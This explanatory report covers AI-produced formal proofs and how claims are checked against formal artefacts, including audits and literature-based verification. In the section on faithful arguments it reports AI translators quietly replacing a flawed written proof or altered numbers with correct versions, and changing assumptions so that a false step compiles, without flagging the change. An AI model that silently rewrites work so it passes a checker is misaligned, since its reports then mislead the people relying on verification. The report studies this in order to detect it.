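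*AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives the Kepler conjecture as an earlier example of formal verification. The conjecture is that the usual way of stacking oranges in a shop fills space as densely as possible. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on thousands of computer calculations, more than the referees could check. In 2014, his team finished a formal proof, using proof assistants to verify both the calculations and the argument that they were enough to prove the conjecture.

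### Three formal results of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote it largely autonomously in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A report on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, adds that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

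Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year project to formalise the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's code, ran comparator on it and found that it checks out. The main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formal proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes, and the two fit together because Lean has checked both. Buzzard also writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the theorem from the work, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. The work did show that AI systems can now formalise thousands of pages of research mathematics in days.

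The second result did change the mathematical record. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are of whole numbers, and their classification lists them all. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues confirm in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

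Most of the errors that the agents found in the published articles were misprints, wrong table entries or missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the literature that were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs to show that its list is complete. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the problem to a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter had assumed that applying a certain operation to any group in a particular family gives another group in that family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), for which the operation gives a group outside the family.

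Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was nevertheless true. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification, helped find another route based on Solomon's 1976 work. Axiom's system then proved a new theorem that closed the gap. So a proof checker doesn't show that a conclusion is false when it rejects the argument for it. Refuting a claim formally requires a proof of its negation, for example a counterexample. The case also shows that an established result can have a gap in its proof, since mathematicians had relied on Walter's argument for forty years.

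The third result refuted a hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. Trying every choice takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed ε > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>ε*n*</sup> steps on the hardest problems, which is still exponential in *n*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had produced. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

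No benchmark could have settled this, because only a proof can bound an algorithm's running time for every *n*. The refutation also shows how a proof checker's verdict depends on assumptions. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct, and a proof checker would still accept them, but they no longer give us reason to think the other problems are hard.

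Each large formal project also makes later ones easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) presents a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anyone can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs, so an AI system working in that field can now start from thousands of machine-checked results instead of formalising them first.

### Checked and unchecked proofs in one release

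On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, only some of them with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced a result on roughly 9% of those problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims that 63% of the results are full solutions and that another 27% solve special cases.

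Leech and colleagues also found that 42% of the results, about 156 of the 372, had a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a lower figure of 22%, or 162 of the 722 manuscripts. The two counts are probably compatible, because a family contains about two manuscripts on average and may need a Lean proof of only its main theorem. All ten of OpenAI's results in August had Lean proofs, so the formalised share had fallen, although the number of formalised results had grown about fifteenfold. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal versions as it obtained them.

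OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). That guide to the release puts a "Lean" badge on each family of results that has a formal version, so readers can see which kind of check a result has received.

A 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI rechecked. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. A reader can therefore inspect the statement in a few minutes and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof, without reading the 199 pages.

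The other manuscript is a 62-page argument about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Its conclusion is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. Until someone confirmed them, even a flawless argument would have shown only that the conclusion holds if those two results do. An unchecked dependency like this works like a `sorry`, except that no command lists it.

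On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error could spread because each manuscript was a separate document that took the others' results as given. In Lean, the two later proofs would have imported the first result, and they could not have passed without a valid proof of it unless someone had inserted a `sorry` or an axiom.

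It is very unlikely that any of the three papers had a complete Lean proof. The kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, and if Lean had accepted a different proof of the same theorem, OpenAI could have replaced the faulty argument. Instead, it withdrew all three. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site 金融界, includes a company spokesperson's explanation that OpenAI withdraws papers when it can't repair them. It mentions no Lean version of any of the three. Neither report directly addresses whether Lean proofs existed, so this conclusion is an inference from how Lean works and how OpenAI acted.

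OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界, the changes repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced an outdated citation. Formalisation would have exposed the faulty proofs and forced the model to state every assumption. It would not have caught the outdated citation, because Lean doesn't check citations. Lean would catch an error that made a statement false, but it would accept a true theorem that differs from the one in the manuscript's abstract.

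The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Readers had only a few days to examine hundreds of long papers, so this figure includes only errors that someone had noticed and OpenAI had acted on. The unformalised results could contain many more. The release also can't show how much formalisation improved accuracy, because the results the model managed to formalise may have been simpler or more carefully written to begin with.

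Critics of the release also objected that outsiders cannot use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. This secrecy limits what mathematicians can learn about how the model works, but it gives them no reason to doubt the formalised theorems, because anyone with enough computing power can run the kernel on them again. Someone still has to read or formalise the proofs in the other manuscripts.

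## Whether the checked statement is the claimed statement

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains that every automatic check has two gaps. The artefact being checked may not match the author's claim, and the verdict on the artefact may be wrong. A reliable tool closes only the second gap. Lean, for example, can't compare a formal theorem with the author's sentence, because the sentence is not part of its input.

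*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the first gap with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. A good formal version states that some point *x* in the set satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. A second version swaps the order, so that for every *y* some *x* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). Lean would accept a proof of either version, although the second, which looks similar, is trivial because *x* can be *y* itself.

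A third version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. This version is false, since an empty set has no point at which *f* could be largest. It is still the closest of the three to the English sentence, which also omits the condition. Mathematicians assume the condition by convention, so the most literal translation of a statement can change its meaning.

### Faithful statements and faithful arguments

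Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it has the same objects, conditions and conclusion as the claim, including exact numbers and the order of "for every" and "there is". Everything the claim mentions must also exist. An artefact is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. A faithful statement is enough for checking whether a theorem is true, but checking whether a written proof is right also requires a faithful argument.

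Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a Lean proof can establish the right theorem without verifying the written proof it was meant to formalise. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. It factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that neither factor is negative. Both steps fail at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative. They then asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a valid proof of the same theorem, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead of the one in the written proof.

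Lean can't accept the wrong factorisation, so no translation could both follow the argument and compile. The model should have reported the error. A prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) asks for this kind of honesty: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Bastounis and colleagues point out that the usual procedure instead rewards replacing the author's argument, because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. In another of their examples, Astra replaced a correct proof about symmetric matrices with a different correct proof.

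Controlled tests show the same behavior. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed single numbers and symbols in written proofs and asked seven models to translate the altered proofs into Lean. Five of the models restored the original number or symbol in about 94% of the outputs that the researchers could classify. The other two, built for translating proofs, still did so in more than half. One altered proof read "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but the translation used 2². All seven models followed changes to a theorem's statement more often than changes to its proof. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may do better, but Astra's handling of the cubic shows that the problem has not disappeared.

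Translators can also make a false step provable by changing what it assumes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a step that assumed 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5 for a real number *x* and had been altered to reach a false conclusion. A specialised translator made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, and any conclusion follows from an assumption that can't be true. General-purpose models repaired errors less often than specialised ones. But a good score on this test doesn't prove that a translator is faithful, since one that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid step would get full marks.

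### A lemma in the Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, fully formalised in Lean, that smooth forces can make a smooth flow break down in finite time. This settled a Millennium problem, one of a list of famous open questions. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written proof with the Lean code.

One lemma concerns an operator *N*, which takes a function's rate of change in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. Undoing *N* can make a function *F* less smooth, and the lemma limits the damage. Write ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> for the largest size that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The written lemma is

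‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C<sub>m</sub>* ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>,

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is a constant that doesn't depend on *F*. The closest Lean theorem gives a bound with *m* + 5 instead of *m* + 4. It is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative of *F*.

A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. A Fourier series writes *F* as a sum of waves, one for each frequency *k*, which here is a pair of whole numbers. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. Undoing *N* multiplies this by at most about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most about |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>. That leaves |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>, and its sum over all nonzero frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses an argument that needs |*k*|<sup>−4</sup>, which is why it requires the extra derivative.

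The written lemma therefore looks right, and the mismatch shows only that Lean did not check it. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean version contains an extra quantity and has a different proof. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, and only the written argument is in doubt.

This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere. The lemma is a separate claim, and anyone who cites it with *m* + 4 is relying on human readers. The problem may become more common. Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a proper explanation. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a way to keep the written and formal proofs consistent, and applies it to Euclid's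 geometry. The system divides the written proof into segments and formalises each one, adding the steps that the proof's author thought too obvious to include, so that an error in the text corresponds to a specific place in the formal version.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. Suppose a textbook author chooses a polynomial *p*(*n*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>k</sub>*) with whole-number coefficients and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>k</sub>*. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if *p* = 0 has a solution for every *n*, then *N* and *r* don't exist and the remark doesn't refer to any number. To translate the remark faithfully, a translator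 has to know whether *N* exists.

No program can decide this for every such polynomial once *k* is at least 9, even with an imaginary device that solves Turing's halting problem and so can tell whether any given program stops. The obvious method is to check *n* = 0, then *n* = 1, and so on. For each *n*, we write a program that tries all values of *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>k</sub>* and stops if it finds a solution, then use the device to learn whether it stops. We will eventually find an *n* with no solution if there is one, but if every *n* has a solution, we will go on checking forever and never learn that *N* doesn't exist. The proof that no cleverer method works uses the fact that polynomial equations can imitate any computer program. More elaborate definitions can make the problem harder still, without limit.

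Lean can accept a statement about a number that doesn't exist. For example, the equation *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x*<sub>1</sub> = *n*, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so no natural number *N* fits the definition. But Lean's library function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and accepts that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

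### What a reader can still settle

The theorem rules out a translator that handles every text and always gives the right answer. Particular cases can still be settled, as this one was with the solution *x*<sub>1</sub> = *n*, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0. A translator may also answer "undecided", or add "if such a number exists" to the formal theorem to make the assumption visible. In ordinary mathematics, an author who defines the smallest number with some property is expected to prove that there is one, and the translator can formalise that proof too.

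It makes sense to ask the author about an ambiguous sentence because the author knows what it was supposed to mean. Eigner and colleagues give a weaker reason. They conclude from the theorem that a person must settle whatever an algorithm can't, but this doesn't quite follow, because people can't solve the halting problem either.

As with the 199-page manuscript on the zeta function, a reader can check the final theorem without checking the whole paper. The Navier-Stokes paper runs to more than 120 pages, but OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository gives the paper's conclusions about the equations in two short theorem statements, one for fluid filling all of space and one for a flow that repeats periodically. To know whether OpenAI solved the official problem, a reader has to compare these statements, and the definitions they use, with the problem's published wording. A comment under Fortnow's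 post argues that an error in encoding the problem is more likely than a bug in Lean, so this comparison is the best use of a reader's time.

*AIProver* (2026), a system for formalising research mathematics, has its model compare the English and Lean statements in both directions. The model must match each object, condition and conclusion in the English to part of the Lean statement, then look for anything in the Lean statement that is missing from the English. In the theorem about maxima, this second check would find the condition that the set is not empty, which a mathematician would recognise as harmless.

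Even a short statement can depend on a convention set many pages earlier. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook in which **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. One Lean translation covered only the complex numbers and remained in an expert-curated benchmark until other experts corrected it.

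Translating a whole book multiplies such risks. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but a user who looked at that book concluded that the true figure was 0%.

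### Auditing the first gap

Eigner and colleagues propose an audit that looks for mismatches between claims and artefacts. It starts from a frozen list of claims in the author's own words, along with every plausible reading of any ambiguous phrase. The AI system then uses that list to write a separate artefact for each tool. It must not translate one tool's code into another's, because that would copy any misreading. The auditor, which can itself be an AI system, sees the claims, the source and the finished artefacts, but not the reasoning of the system that built them. It looks for missing proofs, extra axioms and default values such as Lean's 0 for an empty set.

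The auditor also translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language. For the swapped theorem about maxima, the result would be "for every point, some point has a value at least as large", which is obviously trivial. This works only if the back-translation is faithful. An AI system that recognises a famous theorem may write the familiar version instead of the statement in the code.

A perturbation test avoids this problem by changing one condition, number or piece of data and running the check again. If the check still passes when the change should matter, the artefact never used that item. For example, if an auditor deletes the condition that the set is compact, the proof of the swapped theorem still works, since *x* can still be *y*, but the faithful theorem becomes false, because *f*(*x*) = *x* has no largest value on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints. A pass after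 the change is only a warning, since authors sometimes include conditions that their theorems don't need.

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several ways to detect unfaithful statements, each set to wrongly flag about 3% of faithful ones. Back-translation found 59% of the unfaithful statements, and an AI judge found 63%. The best method found 90% by testing whether the formal statement has the consequences the claim should have. These figures are only a rough guide, partly because the workshop paper reports 2,183 test pairs in its text but 2,132 in its table.

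Their best method also missed an error that is more serious than they recognised. The claim was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same element. The translation used monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. This change makes the theorem false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention. One counterexample is the map that sends 0 to 0 and every other natural number to 1, where the operation is addition on the first side and taking the larger number on the second. This map preserves the structure and sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1.

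At the end of the audit, each claim receives one of five verdicts, here with examples from this section:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The theorem that some point of a non-empty compact set maximises *f* |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | Astra's proof about the cubic |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A Lean proof that keeps the wrong factorisation |
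| Undecided | The audit can't establish whether the artefact matches | A claim with two readings, before the author chooses |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The Navier-Stokes lemma with *m* + 5 |

If several verdicts apply, the audit reports the lowest one in the table. A changed statement ranks below a failed proof because readers would mistake the changed statement for an answer to the author's question.

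A person makes decisions at four points in the procedure. Before the run, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any reading that matters. After the tools finish, the person reviews the readings the system chose. After the audit, for each mismatched check, the person decides whether to retry it, accept the mismatch with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and decides what to change in the paper.

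### One sentence, two readings

Eigner and colleagues tried the tools, though not the audit itself, on two claims. One was that the largest value of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup> for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The function peaks at *x* = 1, where its value is 1/*e*, or about 0.36788, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The system split the claim into these two readings before running any tool. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, refuted the exact reading and proved that the maximum lies between 0.365 and 0.375. A third tool, MATLAB, found the value at *x* = 1 but couldn't prove that no other value is larger, so it left both readings open. The claim's author still has to say which reading was meant.

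The other claim was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. All three tools confirmed it, but the literal back-translation showed that MATLAB had checked only the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. The argument that these six cases are enough was in a comment, which MATLAB doesn't check.

The run demonstrates the method on two claims that each contained a typical ambiguity, so it doesn't show how often the method would find an ambiguity nobody expected. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches their audit catches or how much time it saves. One AI model wrote the artefacts for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times.

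### Why agreement between translators is weak evidence

Suppose three AI systems each misread a claim 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would misread it in only 0.1% of cases. But if the same ambiguous phrase misleads them all, they could agree on the same misreading in 10% of cases. Lean can sometimes prove that two translations are equivalent, but this doesn't show that either matches the original claim. Eigner and colleagues therefore accept agreement as evidence about the second gap only if the tools work in different ways, and they never accept it as evidence about the first.

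Feng and colleagues tested how well AI models judge translations. When given the relevant context, Astra was about 93% accurate at deciding whether a translation was faithful. But it identified every defect in only 34% of the unfaithful translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Asking again helped little, since on average nearly two thirds of the defects were missed in all three attempts.

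The models did worse when the researchers withheld the context, which left some translations faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. Astra labelled only 28% of these as undecidable. When the researchers supplied a context that fixed the reading, Astra judged both versions correctly in 97% of cases. So it could evaluate either reading but usually didn't detect that there were two. In 52 of the 85 cases, it judged both versions correctly with the context but gave a definite verdict in all three attempts without it, so those three answers gave no sign of the ambiguity.

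These repetitions all used the same model, and models from different companies might share fewer mistakes. Either way, if two systems produce theorems that are not equivalent, at least one has misread the claim or the wording is ambiguous, so it is worth asking the author.

### The same gap in a statistical script

A statistical script that runs on the right data can still use a different test or exclusion rule from the one in the paper. Suppose the report on gene G claimed that the gene's higher activity in patients is significant after correction for the fifty genes the system tested. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 50, giving 0.001. If the script omits this step and finds *p* = 0.004, the result will pass the 0.05 threshold, although the claim as written is false. Running the same analysis in another programming language would give 0.004 again, which would confirm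 the calculation but would not reveal the missing correction.

Eigner and colleagues describe a statistics version of their tools, which they have not yet evaluated. This version freezes all the code before the first run, so that nobody can adjust a setting after seeing a result. Published default rules fill in what the author left out. For example, the tools correct for multiple tests only if the plan asks for it, so an author who tests fifty genes but forgets to say so will get an uncorrected result. If a claim has a direction, as in "group B scores higher than group A", but the author hasn't specified a one-sided or two-sided test, the system runs both. The two tests can lead to different verdicts, because a two-sided *p* of 0.08 usually becomes 0.04 in a one-sided test if the difference is in the predicted direction.

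Perturbation tests work on scripts too. The gene report states that the ratio of 1.8 is adjusted for age. An auditor can shuffle the ages among participants and rerun the script. If the ratio stays the same to the last decimal place, the script almost certainly did not use age.

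## Chaining published findings to test a new claim

Most claims in biology and medicine can't be proved from axioms, and often no single paper or dataset settles them. A checker then has to combine findings from several papers. In the best-known early example, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In people with Raynaud's, cold or stress makes small blood vessels narrow sharply, which cuts off blood to the fingers.

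### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

*EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such connections, describes how Swanson searched. He began with the literature on Raynaud's, where a few reports described patients with unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for papers on these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

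*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general method. One group of papers connects A with B, and another connects B with C. If the two groups of researchers don't know of each other, nobody may have noticed that A could affect C. Swanson used this method to find new hypotheses. A supervisor can also use it to test an AI system's claim that A affects C, by looking for published findings that link the two.

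If the papers it linked were right, the chain established that fish oil changes two properties of blood that are abnormal in some Raynaud's patients. This gave researchers a reason to test fish oil as a treatment. They still needed the test because thick blood might accompany the disease without causing attacks, or a tolerable dose might thin the blood too little to matter.

The reason was also not very specific, because such chains are common. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a later program that ranked possible links by the connections they shared in the literature. Fish oil ranked 1,025th for Raynaud's when the program counted shared connections, and 1,512th when it used a more elaborate statistical measure. These ranks measure relevance, not truth, but they show how many other candidates a researcher could have reached by a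 similar route.

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College report a trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's (which occurs by itself), not secondary Raynaud's (which accompanies another disease), a difference that nothing in the chain had predicted.

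The trial was too small to settle the question. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil had a later visit at which cold no longer caused an attack. The trial report gives *p* = 0.05 for this comparison, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small samples, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.16 from the same counts. Later research on supplements for Raynaud's has been inconclusive.

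Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his main point that unconnected literatures can contain new knowledge. That is fair if "can" means "sometimes do", but one encouraging result doesn't show how often such chains lead to true claims.

### How a claim-checking program reaches a verdict

Modern programs automate this kind of reasoning by splitting a claim into atomic claims, which are small enough to check separately. They then retrieve sources for each atomic claim, assess what each source shows, and combine the assessments into a verdict.

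Swanson's hypothesis contains at least four atomic claims: Raynaud's patients have thick blood, fish oil thins blood, thick blood helps to cause attacks, and fish oil thins patients' blood enough to prevent some of them. A source may support a claim, contradict it or provide too little information to judge it. The papers Swanson found supported the first two claims but left open the last two, about cause and size of effect.

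*DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for the retrieval and judging steps. The program first reads the abstract of the paper cited for a claim. If the abstract supports or contradicts the claim, the program stops. Otherwise, it looks for the full text, picks the two passages closest in meaning to the claim, and judges again. The abstract was enough for 67% of claims. The program chose the right label for 86.7% of 91 test claims, 4.5 percentage points more than the best model that read only abstracts. On a test this small, the difference is about four claims.

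The program searches further only when the model labels the abstract insufficient, so a wrong verdict at the first step is never corrected. When an abstract did not settle a claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still labelled the claim as supported 34% of the time. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, labelling the evidence insufficient for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. That error does little harm in this program, because it only triggers another search. But the search can't always succeed, because Sadeghi and colleagues obtained full texts for only 81% of the papers in their dataset.

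*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rules for the last step. The *closed-world* rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while the *open-world* rule accepts any claim the evidence doesn't contradict. In 1986, the closed-world rule would have rejected Swanson's hypothesis because two parts lacked support, and the open-world rule would have accepted it. A supervisor who wants to know whether a claim is established needs the closed-world rule, but should treat the claims it rejects as unestablished, since they may still be true.

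### Do well-supported hypotheses turn out to be true?

Some programs report the share of supported parts instead of a single yes or no. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built one called KnowHD. It takes a hypothesis *h* together with the reasoning that an AI model gave for it, splits both into atomic claims, and calculates

groundedness(*h*) = (atomic claims that existing knowledge supports) / (all atomic claims).

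Xiong and colleagues also created a test called TruthHypo to find out whether a high score predicts a true hypothesis. They started with a database of relations that software had extracted from biomedical papers, such as "this chemical increases the activity of this gene". Models could consult relations published before 2023 and were tested on pairs whose relation first appeared in papers from 2024 onwards. Xiong and colleagues kept a new relation only if several papers had reported it. The models' training data ended before 2024, so they had to infer the answers. For each of 2,024 pairs, a model chose one of three answers, which were two opposite effects and "no relation".

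The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 61.8% of the time from memory and 67.0% with access to the older relations and papers. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 43.2% to 39.6% with the same access. All four models were better at detecting that two things were related than at identifying how. The "no relation" label means only that the database contained no link between the pair, so the test may have marked some correct predictions as wrong.

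Groundedness helped separate true hypotheses from false ones. With access to the older relations and papers, GPT-4o-mini was correct on 61.0% of chemical-gene pairs. Among hypotheses with groundedness above 80%, it was correct on 72.8%, so more than a quarter of these were still wrong. Xiong and colleagues also had the model write five hypotheses for each pair and kept the best-grounded one, which raised its accuracy across all three kinds of pair from 59.9% to 63.4%.

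An AI system can raise its groundedness score by adding true but irrelevant statements. Two of the four parts of Swanson's hypothesis had support, which gives a score of 50%. Adding seven statements such as "Raynaud's affects the fingers" would raise the score to 9/11, or 82%, without adding any evidence that fish oil works. A reader should therefore look at which parts lack support, and not only at how many.

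Xiong and colleagues also tested KnowHD on hypotheses that were not limited to three labels. They formed 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and asked two experts which was more likely to be true. The experts chose the well-grounded one 59% of the time. The reported *p*-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test on 108 independent judgements, two for each pair. But the experts agreed on 80% of the pairs, so their judgements were not independent. With one judgement per pair, the same percentage would give a *p*-value of about 0.09. The experts judged only which hypothesis seemed more likely, so the result is weak evidence of which ones were true.

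### False claims made from true parts

A claim can be false even when part of it is true. Suppose a drug lowers average blood pressure from 150 to 140 in men and from 145 to 138 in women. A reader can see at a glance that the first part of the claim "the drug lowered blood pressure in both men and women, with a larger effect in women" is true. To see that the second part is false, the reader has to calculate the fall in each group from the four numbers and compare 10 in men with 7 in women.

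Liu and colleagues argue that standard tests rarely include such claims. Test designers usually make a false claim by changing one prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model can score well by checking only the most prominent details. To create harder claims, they took a true claim with its evidence and drew a graph with three levels. The lowest level had five facts found directly in the evidence, the middle had three relations that each combined at least two facts, and the top had three conclusions that each combined at least two relations. An AI model altered one relation or conclusion and rewrote the claim to match, leaving the five facts intact. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left about 200 for each of three existing benchmarks.

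Averaged over eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the shares of correct verdicts were:

| Evidence | True claims | Ordinary false claims | Compound false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial reports | 80.4% | 90.3% | 81.3% |
| Tables in papers | 73.9% | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Charts in papers | 65.8% | 86.0% | 72.6% |

Every model did worse on the compound claims for every kind of evidence. The smallest drop was 2 percentage points, for GPT-5.4 on tables. The largest was almost 27, for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where it rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of compound ones. Newer models may do better, although the gap did not close in larger models of the Qwen3 family.

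A model might fail because it doesn't find the relevant facts or because it can't combine them. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the models the five facts, which made no consistent difference. Adding the relations between the facts helped. When the models also received the conclusions, they made very few mistakes on trial reports and tables, but they had little left to do except compare the claim with the right answer. The main difficulty therefore seems to be combining facts. This weakens Liu and colleagues' other explanation, that the models check only the most prominent part of a claim, because a model that checks every part but gets the comparison wrong would make the same errors.

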